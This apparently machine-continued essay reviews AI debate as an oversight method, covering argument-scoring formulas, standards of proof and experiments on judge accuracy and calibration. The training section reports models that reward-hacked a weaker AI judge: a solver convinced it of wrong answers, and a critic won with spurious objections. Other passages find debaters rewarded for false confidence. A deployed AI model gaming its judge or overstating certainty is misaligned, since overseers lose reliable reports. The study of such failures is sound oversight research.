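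A judge could use coherence to check their own probabilities for contradictions. If they give 80% to an argument and 50% to a direct refutation of it, at least one number is wrong, because the two can't total more than 100%. The check doesn't work for objections that only weaken an argument. For example, a laboratory that had no license may still have run a good study.

The constellations and epistemic approaches deal with different kinds of uncertainty, so *A Labelling Framework for Probabilistic Argumentation* (2017) combines them. But neither approach can make up for missing evidence. Thimm calculated average beliefs for his five drugs over all the assignments that obey both rules. The averages, which ranged from 14% to 64%, depended only on which drugs interfered with which, not on any data about how well the drugs worked.

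### Scoring arguments with DF-QuAD

Dung's model has attacks but no supporting arguments. Quantitative bipolar argumentation frameworks include both, and give each argument a base score between 0 and 1, which is its strength before other arguments support or attack it. A formula then calculates its final strength. A common formula is DF-QuAD, which Rago, Toni and colleagues presented in *Discontinuity-Free Decision Support with Quantitative Argumentation Debates*. Recent work with language models, including *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (2026), still uses it.

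DF-QuAD first combines the supporters. If their strengths are s₁, s₂ and so on, their combined support is

S = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…

The same formula gives the combined attack, T. If the base score is b, the final strength is

b + (1 − b)(S − T) when S is at least T, and

b − b(T − S) when T is larger.

The calculation starts with arguments that have no supporters or attackers and works up to the main claim.

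With an older formula, QuAD, adding a very weak argument could sharply change a claim's strength. Suppose a claim has a base score of 0.5 and an attacker of strength 1, so its final strength is 0. Adding a supporter of strength 0.01 raises that to about 0.25 under QuAD, but only to 0.005 under DF-QuAD.

Suppose the claim that the drug will succeed has a base score of 0.5, one supporting argument of strength 0.8 and one attacking argument of strength 0.6. DF-QuAD gives the claim a final strength of 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.6.

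We can also treat these numbers as independent evidence and use Bayes' rule. A supporter that would take a judge from 50% to 80% on its own multiplies the odds by 4, and an attacker of strength 0.6 divides them by 1.5. Even odds then become 2.67 to 1, or about 73%.

If Alice repeats her supporting argument in different words, without adding evidence, and the judge enters it as a new argument, the combined support rises to 0.96 and the final strength to 0.68. A judge using Bayes' rule would make a larger error by treating the repeat as independent. But that judge can instead give the repeat a factor of 1, whereas DF-QuAD has no way to record that two arguments rely on the same study.

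| Arguments, with a base score of 0.5 | DF-QuAD | Bayes' rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supporter of 0.8, attacker of 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| The same, with the supporter repeated | 0.68 | 0.73 (0.91 if the judge misses the repetition) |
| Supporter of 0.5 only | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Twenty supporters of 0.545, attacker of 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.91 |

The last row is the earlier case of twenty small studies against one strong item. Combined support can't exceed 1, so no number of supporters can raise the claim's strength above 0.6 while the attacker's is 0.8.

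Part of the difference comes from the scale, because a strength of 0.5 counts as support in DF-QuAD but as no evidence in our reading of Bayes' rule. We could correct for this by doubling each number and subtracting 1, so that 0.8 becomes 0.6. DF-QuAD would then agree with Bayes' rule whenever there is only one argument, and would give 0.70 in the first row. But the twenty studies would still reach only 0.63.

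Developers could calibrate the scores afterwards by checking how often claims with a strength of 0.6 turn out true. Calibration can't fully fix the scores, because it would give the first and last rows the same probability. Both have a strength of 0.60, but the evidence supports 73% in one case and 91% in the other.

A claim's final score depends on which formula is used. In *Double Rectified Linear Unit-based Modular Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Framework*, Alfano, Greco and colleagues (2026) describe a claim about jobs with a base score of 0.5, an attacking argument scored 0.9, and supporting arguments scored 0.1 and 0.2. DF-QuAD gives the claim 0.19, while two other published formulas give it 0.37 and 0.41. They propose new formulas and assess them by whether the results seem intuitive and satisfy general principles, but neither test measures calibration.

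It is also often unclear what the scores are meant to measure. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025) describes the QuAD score as an argument's overall "persuasiveness or acceptability", which isn't the same as its probability of being true. Prakken (2021) notes that many applications treat the items in an argument graph as statements that can be true or false, although the theory was originally about arguments, which lead from premises to a conclusion. A judge may believe that a drug will succeed but think that a particular argument for that conclusion is bad.

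The graph is more useful to a debate judge than the final score because it shows which arguments support which claims, and anyone can change a base score and see how the conclusion changes.

### Forecasting with argument graphs

*Forecasting Argumentation Frameworks* (Irwin, Rago and Toni, 2022) uses argument strengths to check people's forecasts, not as probabilities. The group starts from a base rate, and then someone proposes a new probability. Other members argue that it is too low or too high, and add arguments for and against those objections. Each member votes on these supporting and opposing arguments. DF-QuAD uses the member's votes to score the objections, and the member's confidence score is the average strength of the "too low" objections minus that of the "too high" ones.

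A member's forecast must then fit their own votes. In the paper's example, someone proposes a 75% chance that the organizers will cancel or postpone the Tokyo Olympics, and Alice's confidence score is −0.5. She may lower the forecast by up to half, to 37.5%, but may not raise it. To forecast 20%, she has to change her votes or add an argument.

The limit on the change depends on the question's wording. If the proposal is a 5% chance of cancellation and Alice's score is +0.5, her forecast can be no higher than 7.5%. If the question is whether the Games will go ahead, the same proposal is 95% and her score is −0.5, so her forecast can be as low as 47.5%, which means a 52.5% chance of cancellation. A limit on the change in log-odds would avoid this.

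Irwin and colleagues tested the method on four past debates from Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, with 698 forecasts and 1,072 comments from 242 users. They simulated the votes from the comments, and gave an argument a neutral vote of 0.5 if the user hadn't mentioned it. The rules rejected 82% of the forecasts, and the program replaced each of these with the nearest permitted one. Overall, the Brier score improved from 0.217 to 0.204, or about 6%. It improved in three debates and got worse in the other, from 0.174 to 0.216. (The paper gives an average improvement of 33%, which doesn't follow from these results.)

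The arguments may not have caused even this small gain. The proposed probability was always the average of recent forecasts, so every replacement moved a forecast toward the average. That can improve scores by itself, and the experiment had no comparison group in which forecasts moved toward the average without arguments.

Gorur, Rago and Toni (2026), in *Retrieval- and Argumentation-Enhanced Multi-Agent LLMs for Judgmental Forecasting*, had language models write the arguments. Each model wrote one argument for a forecast and one against it, and in some versions also wrote one argument supporting and one attacking each of those. The models also assigned the base scores, and DF-QuAD calculated the forecast's strength. Some models could read summaries of articles from *The New York Times* or *The Guardian*.

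The system then combined the graphs from two or three models. It merged arguments with similar meanings if they supported or attacked the same claim, and usually did better when it averaged their base scores than when it kept the highest. In the repeated-supporter example, merging would keep the final strength at 0.6. But similar meaning is only a rough sign that arguments share evidence. The system might merge arguments from two independent studies because their results are similar, and it would still count two very different arguments from the same study separately.

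Gorur and colleagues tested six small models on 2,923 questions from Good Judgment Open and 388 from Metaculus, another forecasting site. The models' training data ended before the events in the questions. News articles helped more on the Metaculus questions, where they raised one model's accuracy from 68% to 81%. Combining models had mixed effects. With articles from *The Guardian*, two models scored 80% and 79% on Metaculus separately and 81% together. In a version with two layers of arguments and no articles, another pair scored 56% and 63% on Good Judgment Open separately, but only 43% together. Combinations of three models often did better than most of the individual models, but not always better than the best one.

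These results cover only accuracy, so they don't show whether the strengths are calibrated.

Borrowing from this work, a judge could have debaters argue over whether the current probability is too high or too low, as Alice does in prover-estimator debate. The judge could also merge repeated arguments before weighing them, as long as the judge checks where each argument's evidence comes from.

### Treating arguments as evidence

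The psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford start from probability instead. In their Bayesian account, an argument is good if it should change a reasonable person's credence, and its strength depends on the likelihood ratio of the evidence. They used this account to explain why some arguments that textbooks list as fallacies are quite reasonable.

An argument from ignorance can be bad, as in "ghosts exist because nobody has proved that they don't", or good, as in "this drug is safe because many studies found no side effects". Suppose a study would find side effects 30% of the time if the drug is unsafe and 5% of the time if it is safe. Finding none is then 1.36 times as likely if the drug is safe as if it is unsafe. If a judge starts out 50% confident that the drug is safe, one such study raises that to 58%, and ten independent ones raise it to 95%. Nobody has a comparable test for ghosts,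 so the lack of disproof tells us very little.

The same reasoning applies to Beth Barnes's problem of obfuscated arguments. If Bob would find a flaw in Alice's argument 90% of the time when there is one, his failure to find any multiplies the odds that the argument is sound by ten. If he would find it only 10% of the time, his failure multiplies those odds by only about 1.1. So the judge needs to know how often debaters find flaws in similar arguments, which developers could measure by planting flaws.

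Bayesian argumentation also explains how to treat a debater's bare assertions. If the rules require Alice to argue that the drug will succeed, she will say so whether or not it is true. Her assertion therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change the judge's estimate. The judge should count only what she can show and what Bob fails to rebut.

Likelihood ratios are hard to find, as the dispute over Alice's seventh study shows. Arguments that share evidence also need conditional estimates. For each new argument, the judge should ask how likely it would be if each answer were correct, given everything the debaters have already said. This is hard to estimate, but unlike DF-QuAD, it makes the judge consider repetition.

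### From a credence to a verdict

Sometimes the judge has to give a verdict, as when a regulator must approve or refuse a drug. Lawyers deal with this through standards of proof, which set how strong a case must be, and burdens of proof, which determine who loses if it isn't strong enough. Thomas Gordon, Henry Prakken and Douglas Walton built both into Carneades, a computer model of argument.

In Carneades, different questions in the same debate can have different standards. Under the weakest, one defensible argument in favor is enough. Under a version of the civil courts' "preponderance of the evidence", the strongest argument in favor must outweigh the strongest one against. Neither repeating an argument nor adding independent evidence helps under this rule, so the twenty small studies would lose to the single strong item even though together they outweigh it. Oren, Norman and Preece, in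 *Subjective Logic and Arguing with Evidence*, describe a framework that lets several arguments add up and also allows for burdens of proof.

If the judge already has a credence, the standard of proof can be a threshold that depends on the loss from each mistake. Suppose the loss is 9 units for wrongly accepting that a drug will succeed and 1 unit for wrongly rejecting it. A judge with credence p should accept when 9(1 − p) is less than p, so the threshold is 90%. At 70%, the expected loss is 2.7 from accepting and 0.7 from rejecting, so the verdict is "not proved". If the two losses were equal, the threshold would be 50%, and a credence of 70% would be enough to accept.

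A claim that isn't proved may still be true. The claim that the drug will fail would also lose if it had to reach 90%, because its probability is only 30%. With that threshold, the side with the burden of proof loses whenever the credence is between 10% and 90%. Developers should therefore set the burden and the threshold before the debate, so that the judge can't choose them to get a preferred answer.

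The threshold should also apply to the final claim, not to each step separately. Suppose a drug must be both effective and safe to be approved, and the judge treats the two claims as independent and gives each a 70% probability. Each claim passes a 50% threshold, but the chance that both are true is only 49%.

Even when a decision needs a verdict, the judge can also report a credence, and developers can reward the debaters based on that credence. A debater rewarded only for the verdict gains nothing by correcting the judge's credence from 50% to 70% if the threshold for the verdict is 90%.

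## How accurate and how calibrated are judges in debate experiments?

A 90% threshold for accepting a claim gives little protection against false claims if judges who report 90% confidence are right only 75% of the time. Several debate experiments have tested human and AI judges, and some recorded the judges' confidence as well as their verdicts.

### Debates about hidden stories

Michael and colleagues ran their debates with nineteen people, most of them from New York University's debate team, who took turns as debaters and judges. The debaters had read a story that the judge couldn't see. Judges picked the right answer in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate lost this advantage, with accuracy of 78% in debate and 80% in consultancy. GPT-4 often repeated quotations it had already used. It was also bad at defending wrong answers, so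 a dishonest GPT-4 consultant did little harm. Dishonest human consultants deceived the judge 40% of the time.

The average gap between judges' final credences and their accuracy was 0.11 in the human debates and 0.17 in the human consultancies. Debate judges tended to be underconfident at credences below 90% and overconfident above that. When they assigned an answer a credence of at least 95%, they were right 88% of the time.

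We can use the judges' log scores to see how much their miscalibration hurt them. A judge who always gave their favored answer 84%, and was right 84% of the time, would average −0.63 bits. The actual judges averaged about −0.8 bits before the deduction for extra rounds, so they lost more by misjudging their own reliability than they gained by telling clear debates from doubtful ones. In the human consultancies, they did no better than the −1 bit they would have earned by always saying 50%.

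These judges also learned the right answer after every debate, so they could correct their habits. Later judges may not have that advantage.

Khan and colleagues used similar stories with AI debaters and found a larger benefit:

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

"Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers" made debaters more persuasive by generating several drafts of each argument and keeping the one that another model predicted the judge would like best. This raised judges' accuracy in debate and lowered it in consultancy. Human judges were also better calibrated after debates than after consultancies. Among judgments above any given confidence level, debate had a lower error rate than consultancy.

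Arnesen, Rein and Michael went further in 2024 by training the debaters. Their models practiced against copies of themselves on a two-choice version of the same reading questions, which made the judge more accurate.

### When nothing is hidden

In all these experiments, the debaters could quote a text that the judge had never seen. Debate may have helped simply because it showed the judge more of the text.

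The 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues measured the accuracy of AI judges on nine sets of questions, using 128 questions from each. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every set. A fairer comparison is with a judge who answers alone. Debate led to more accurate answers than that when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, though a judge who could read the text did better still. On the other questions, which covered subjects such as mathematics and logic, debate gave a weaker judge a small advantage or none.

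Consultancy is easy to beat because the consultant is assigned the wrong answer half the time, so Kenton and colleagues also let the AI choose its side. With a single consultant, the judge believed the AI equally often whether it had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. With an opponent present, the judge rejected wrong choices much more often and accepted right ones slightly less often.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when an opponent helps. One model proposes a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a second model, the critic, says whether it agrees. A weaker judge then rules on whether the solution is correct. In the consultancy version, the judge hears only the proposer. The experiments used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles, with five pairings of a stronger model and a weaker judge.

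The performance measure was macro-F1, which averages how well the judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones, so a judge can't get a good score by approving everything.

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Gain over consultancy, in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 (7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 |
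| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 (could be chance) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (could be chance) |

In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge stopped checking. When gpt-oss-20B reached a correct verdict, it had worked through the problem itself 67–82% of the time in consultancy, but only 16–31% of the time with a critic present. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, and the successful ones also involved the most capable models.

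Rebuttals made no difference to the verdicts. All the benefit came from a single critique, probably because the judge could test it. For example, if a critic names an input that makes a program fail, the judge can trace what the program does with it. In the drug trial, the judge could check that a similar drug had failed, but not how much that failure should lower the probability of success.

### Judges who already have an opinion

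People usually have views about vaccines before they judge a debate, which is rarely true of the plot of an obscure story. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 Americans to judge 121 claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views. The other half believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks don't work. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultants, and the judges could question them over three rounds.

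Across 448 sessions of each kind, judges' accuracy rose from 63% to 70% in debate and fell from 61% to 60% in consultancy. Judges with mainstream views were 15 percentage points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. For skeptics the difference was 5 points, which could be due to chance. The danger of a single adviser was clearest when judges started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, as only 49% of them kept the right answer.

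Debate also improved the judges' Brier scores, from 0.272 to 0.231 (lower is better), while consultancy worsened them, from 0.266 to 0.335. Always answering 50% would score 0.25, so judges did only slightly better than that after debate and worse after consultancy. Judges who were right 70% of the time and always reported 70% would have scored 0.21.

These calibration results are less certain because of how confidence was measured. Judges rated their confidence in their own answer from 0 to 100, and the analysis compared those ratings directly with accuracy, treating a rating of 10 as a 10% chance of being right. But a judge who is guessing between "true" and "false" has a 50% chance of being right, and might reasonably rate their confidence near 0.

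The other problem is that the debates came after the consultancies. Rahman and colleagues chose 51 of the 68 people for the debates, favoring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well in the consultancies. These judges had also gained practice. They started the debates with about the same accuracy as the consultancy group, so they didn't know much more about COVID-19. But more careful judges might have improved under either format.

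In their 2026 experiment, Carro and colleagues avoided this by having each person judge only one session. They analyzed judgments from 507 people and used 100 pairs of statements about technologies such as supersonic aircraft and quantum computers. About half the judges in each condition started with a false belief about the general topic, for example that nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides.

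Here are the judges' average accuracy and confidence before and after each procedure. The last row is for people who had already read a debate and then discussed it in small groups:

| Procedure | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Confidence before | Confidence after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consultancy | 51% | 49% | 57 | 73 |
| Debate | 41% | 58% | 58 | 68 |
| Discussion after a debate | 63% | 62% | 66 | 71 |

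After debate, 19 of the 92 judges switched from the wrong answer to the right one and four switched the other way, which is good evidence that debate helped them. The comparison with consultancy is weaker because the debate group's initial accuracy happened to be below the 50% expected from guessing, which left it more room to improve. The two groups' final accuracies differ by 9 points, little more than one standard error.

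Confidence rose in all three procedures, but accuracy rose only in debate. The gap between confidence and accuracy shrank from 17 points to 10 in debate and grew from 6 to 25 in consultancy. The confidence ratings aren't strictly probabilities, however, because the scale ran from "not at all confident" to "extremely confident".

Judges' confidence partly predicted their accuracy. Among people who had read a debate on the question they were judging, 61% were right overall, compared with 75% of those who rated their confidence at 85 or more. Developers could therefore use confidence to choose which verdicts to trust, but a rating of 85 doesn't mean an 85% chance of being right.

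### AI judges and panels

AI judges would be much cheaper than people, but debate helped them less reliably in Carro and colleagues' experiment. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, fell from 72% to 48%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, which could be due to chance, while its average confidence barely changed, from 86 to 85.

The models already knew most of the answers, so Carro and colleagues also gave some judges false beliefs to start from. With these false beliefs, Claude Sonnet 4 started at 13% accuracy and ended at 8%, while still reporting a confidence of 80. The prompt told it both to keep its assigned perspective and to revise it if the arguments were strong enough, so we can't tell how much of this result came from resisting the arguments and how much from following the instruction to keep its perspective.

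Rahman and colleagues got a more encouraging result when they gave GPT-4o the backgrounds and beliefs of their human participants. With these personas, GPT-4o reached 78.5% accuracy in debate, compared with 70% for the participants themselves and for GPT-4o without a persona. Additional tests on climate claims used only AI judges. On both topics, the models' accuracy fell sharply when a consultant argued for the wrong answer, while debate gave more stable results.

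Adding more judges might cancel out individual mistakes. After their experiment, Carro and colleagues put their human judges into groups of three and counted the votes. The majority was right 62.5% of the time, and a vote weighted by confidence was right 65.3% of the time. There were only 72 groups, so the weighted vote was right in just two more groups than the majority vote.

Increasing a panel of AI judges from three to seven didn't significantly help. When the judges were all copies of one model, they tended to adopt the majority view whether or not it was right. In three-judge panels, 26% of judges who were alone in holding the right general belief gave up a correct answer during discussion, while 18% of those who were alone in holding the false belief adopted the correct one. Requiring a consensus lowered accuracy from 49% to 44%. Discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64% in seven-judge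 panels that mixed models and personas, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from each.

### Training debaters against a judge

A reliable judge may become less reliable once a model trains against it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this by training a Gemini 2.5 Flash model to solve competition mathematics problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, supplied the reward by judging whether each answer was correct. RLAIF means reinforcement learning from AI feedback, and reward hacking means getting a high reward by exploiting flaws in the measure of success.

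Without an opponent, the solver learned to convince the judge of wrong answers, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. When a second copy of the model criticized each solution, the judge stayed about as reliable for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one, compared with 77.3% when it was trained directly on the answer key. With a critic, accuracy also stayed near its peak, which is more useful than the higher peak because developers without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

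The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every debate. Limiting objections to 150 words prevented this but left some too brief to be clear. In a similar experiment in 2026, Wells and colleagues found that solutions improved but the critic fooled the judge with spurious objections.

In the Gemini experiment, the same judge gave eight verdicts, and the debater's reward was the share that favored it. That share isn't a credence, just as the share of the ten judges' votes on a drug isn't one.

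### Measuring the advantage of honesty

Judge accuracy can be a misleading way to compare oversight methods. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) gives the example of a judge who believes whatever an AI says. The version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet tested in the paper chose to argue for the correct answer on more than 90% of a sample of school mathematics problems, so this judge would be right equally often, even though nothing would stop the model from lying.

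They propose the agent score difference, which measures how much more an AI earns by arguing for the truth. Run the procedure once with an agent that argues for the true answer and once with an agent that argues for the false one. If the judge's credence in the agent's answer is t in the first run and f in the second, the score is

log t − log f.

A judge with credence 0.8 in the truthful agent's answer and 0.6 in the lying agent's gets a score of about 0.29 in natural logs. The two credences can add up to more than 1 because they come from separate conversations. A judge who believes everything has credence 1 in both answers and scores zero.

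The agent score difference also removes the need to guess how often a consultant will lie, because it measures honest and dishonest consultants separately. The accuracy of consultancy depends heavily on whether consultants argue for the wrong answer half the time or choose which answer to argue for.

In a small test by Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues, with 100 mathematics problems and GPT-4o-mini as the judge, debate scored highest. Consultancy scored lower than a setup in which the judge answered alone and the agent was rewarded for agreeing. They used a Brier-based score to avoid infinite values.

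The measure requires a true answer, and it rewards overconfidence when the evidence supports only a probability. Suppose two identical debaters argue simultaneously about the drug trial, which has a 70% chance of success. The judge reads the same debate whichever side turns out to be true, so t and f add up to 1. If the judge ends at 70% for success, the score is 0.85 when the trial succeeds and −0.85 when it fails, for an average of 0.34. If the debaters push the judge to 95%, the average rises to 1.18. The Brier version is 2(t − f), and its average is also highest when the judge is certain of success.

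We could keep the basic idea by redefining honesty. We would then compare the average reward of a debater who says 70% with that of one who says 95%, over many questions with equally strong evidence.

### Which experiments measured calibration?

All these experiments used questions with an answer key, but they recorded different things about the judges' confidence:

| Experiment | Source of the answer key | Information about confidence |
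| --- | --- | --- |
| Michael and colleagues | Readers of the full story | Credences, log scores and calibration error |
| Khan and colleagues | Readers of the full story | Confidence ratings and calibration |
| Rahman and colleagues | Experts using journal articles | Confidence ratings, Brier scores and calibration |
| Carro and colleagues, 2026 | The researchers, using sources such as NASA | Confidence ratings, and accuracy at high confidence |
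| Elasky and colleagues | Program tests and puzzle solutions | None in the main results, which use yes-or-no verdicts |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2026 | Reference answers | Share of eight verdicts |

The main results of Kenton and colleagues' 2024 study are accuracies on existing sets of test questions.

Carro and colleagues explain that researchers keep choosing such questions because the topics on which people have the strongest opinions often have no agreed answer. An experiment on those topics could show that a debate changed people's minds, but not that it improved their judgment.

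An answer key doesn't remove all uncertainty. After each session, Michael and colleagues asked the debaters whether the keyed answer was correct, and about 10% of the ratings were "totally ambiguous". On questions rated this way, the judge had to guess what the question writer had in mind, which is a different skill from estimating whether a drug will work.

### What follows for a 70% question?

Hearing only one side makes people too confident. In the experiments that measured human judges' confidence, judges were better calibrated, or at least less overconfident, after debate than after consultancy. This is the clearest lesson that should carry over, since it probably doesn't depend on the question having a known answer. A judge who hears only the encouraging early study would likely overestimate the drug's chances. In a debate, the opponent would at least mention the similar drugs that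 failed.

Good calibration on questions with an answer key doesn't show that a debate will leave the judge at the right probability on other questions. Suppose a procedure always moves the judge to 95% for the side with the better evidence. On reading questions, that side might be right 95% of the time, so the judge would be perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of about 0.05. On drug trials where the evidence supports 70%, the same procedure would score about 0.27, worse than the 0.25 from saying 50% every time.

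Accuracy is even less informative. On questions like the drug trial, nobody can be right more than 70% of the time on average, and differences in accuracy between procedures shrink. Suppose judges pick the side the evidence favors 84% of the time after debate and 74% after consultancy, as in Michael and colleagues' experiment. If the favored side is right only 70% of the time, their accuracies would be about 64% and 60%. Researchers would need about 1,200 independent sessions of each kind before the expected gap reached two standard errors.

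Measuring the judges' credences directly would be more efficient but would still take many questions. In the earlier comparison of Alice and Bob, the expected Brier advantage of 70% over 80% took about 340 questions to reach two standard errors. Michael and colleagues had 154 human debates, and only 92 people in the 2026 experiment gave a verdict, before any group discussion was planned, on the question they had just seen debated.

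The debaters in these experiments also argued for an answer, or for or against a proposed solution. Judges could report a probability such as 70%, but no debater was assigned to defend one. We therefore can't tell from the results whether a debater who says 70% would persuade a judge when the opponent says 95%.

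## Do judges prefer confident debaters to calibrated ones?

Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, asked college students to compare two fictional financial advisers, one reasonably well calibrated and one overconfident, who gave probabilities that various stocks would rise. In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. Wake Forest University (2001) reported that the advisers judged 24 stocks and two thirds of the students would rather hire the overconfident one.

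Price and Stone explain this with the confidence heuristic, the assumption that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often. In the drug trial, Alice at 70% and Bob at 95% both consider success more likely than failure, so they will be right equally often. A judge who relies on the heuristic would still expect Bob to be right more often.

According to *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*, the confidence heuristic, which is the tendency to treat confidence as a sign of knowledge, should matter most when people can't easily put their reasons into arguments. When a solution can be shown to be correct, someone who knows it can sometimes persuade others without sounding confident. But a debater who says the evidence supports a probability of 70%, not 95%, can't demonstrate this in the same way.

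### Confidence pays until errors show

Confidence can backfire when people find out that the speaker was wrong. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues tested this with mock witnesses in two experiments (*Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, 2007). Jarrett describes both experiments in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error* (2007).

In the first experiment, 48 students each read one of four versions of a trial transcript. In the two versions where the witness made no known error, students found a witness who was absolutely sure more credible than one who admitted doubt. In the other two, the witness got the time of a theft wrong by an hour and a half, and students found the sure witness less credible. In the second experiment, 103 people judged two witnesses who disagreed about a car accident. They believed the confident witness more until they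 learned that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day. They then believed the unconfident one more.

In *The benefits of knowing what you know (and what you don't)*, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney (2008) conclude from two further experiments that neither confidence nor accuracy alone explains whom people believe. People assume confidence is a good sign until they see evidence of how well it matches accuracy, and then they judge others by that match.

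Judging speakers by their calibration takes effort. *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before* describes an experiment in which two witnesses were each right once and wrong once. One was confident both times, and the other was confident only when right. Adults later trusted the second witness, but adults doing another mental task at the same time trusted the first, as did children of five and six. A judge following a long technical debate may be in much the same position as the distracted adults.

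In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) varied how easily people could check an adviser's accuracy. Participants guessed strangers' weights from head-and-shoulders photographs, received an adviser's estimate, and could then revise their guess. Confident advisers were about 95% sure that the weight lay in a particular ten-pound range, and unconfident ones were about 30% sure. Half the advisers of each kind were right five times in a row, and the rest were wrong all five times.

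In the second experiment, with 377 people, some learned after each photograph whether the adviser had been right. Others never found out. A third group could buy this information for one lottery ticket, half the most they could earn on a photograph. The table shows how far people moved from their own guess toward the adviser's, where 100% means adopting it completely:

| Information about the adviser's accuracy | Confident adviser | Unconfident adviser |
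| --- | --- | --- |
| Free | 72% | 63% (the difference could be chance) |
| For sale | 77% | 54% |
| None | 93% | 60% |

Advisers' confidence also made people less likely to check their advice. Only 35% of those with a confident adviser ever bought information, compared with 53% of those with an unconfident one. Confident advisers had about twice as much influence as unconfident ones among people who bought none, but confidence made no difference among buyers, although buyers may have been more careful to begin with.

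Even free information didn't make confident but wrong advisers significantly less influential than unconfident advisers who were just as wrong, though it did make people rate the confident ones as the least credible of all.

Real debaters would also be harder to catch than advisers who are wrong five times in a row. Suppose Bob gives a 95% chance of success to drugs that succeed 70% of the time. Each result gives the judge, on average, about 0.47 bits of evidence that Bob's 95% means 70%. After ten results, the odds that it does are typically about 25 to 1. If he says 80% instead, it takes about 115 results to reach the same odds. The judge gets no such evidence on questions that never resolve.

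### AI judges and hedged answers

Many AI judges mark answers down for expressing doubt. Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, gave five models a question, a reference answer and another answer to grade. They added phrases such as "I am confident that" or "I'm not sure, but" to the graded answers without changing their content. The judges only had to say whether each answer was correct. Here is how often they accepted correct answers written by GPT-4:

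| Judge | Plain answer | With a confident phrase | With a hedge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |

The penalty was smaller on answers from a different system, where GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell by 7 points instead of 19.

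Correct but hedged answers can also lose to wrong ones. Llama-3-8B chose a correct answer over an incorrect one 77% of the time when neither included a hedge or a confident phrase, but 47% of the time when only the correct answer was hedged. GPT-4o's accuracy fell only from 93% to 88%. Adding confident phrases didn't help, since most judges preferred plain statements. A debater trained against such judges would learn to leave out "I'm not sure", but not necessarily to add "certainly".

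People who graded the same kind of answers were right 87.3% of the time on plain answers and 87.0% on hedged ones. This fits the research on advisers, because these graders had the reference answer and didn't need to infer anything from the tone. Most of the AI judges still reacted to the hedges, even though they had the reference answer too.

Job interviews are closer to an uncertain debate, because there is no answer key. Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025), in *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, had seven models score interview answers on a five-point scale. Each answer came in a hedged and a confident version with the same content. The hedged versions averaged 2.61 and the confident ones 3.28, so hedging cost about 20% of the score. (The paper's abstract says 25.6%, which is roughly the gap as a share of the lower score.)

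The bias also affects the reward models that developers use to score answers during training. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them, including the leader on a standard benchmark, by comparing "The answer is X" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X". All five models preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same wrong answer with a hedge. Hedging the correct answer reduced the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong one by an average of 22.6%. If developers trained debaters with such a model as the judge, the debaters would learn to sound certain.

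These experiments don't quite test the drug-trial case. The researchers added hedges whether or not the answer was in doubt, as in "I'm not sure, but the first prime number that comes after 50 is 53". A calibrated debater would be sure of that, so it is reasonable for judges to penalize the hedge somewhat. The experiments also used verbal hedges, and a judge may react differently to a numerical probability such as "70%".

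### Debaters who both expect to win

AI debaters can be overconfident even without a judge to impress. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, ran 60 debates on policy questions among ten models. After each of three speeches, the models privately stated their chance of winning. Only one side can win, so calibrated debaters would average 50%. They averaged 73% after their opening speeches, before seeing any opposing argument, and 83% after their final ones. A debater who always said 83% and won half the time would have a Brier score of 0.36, much worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%.

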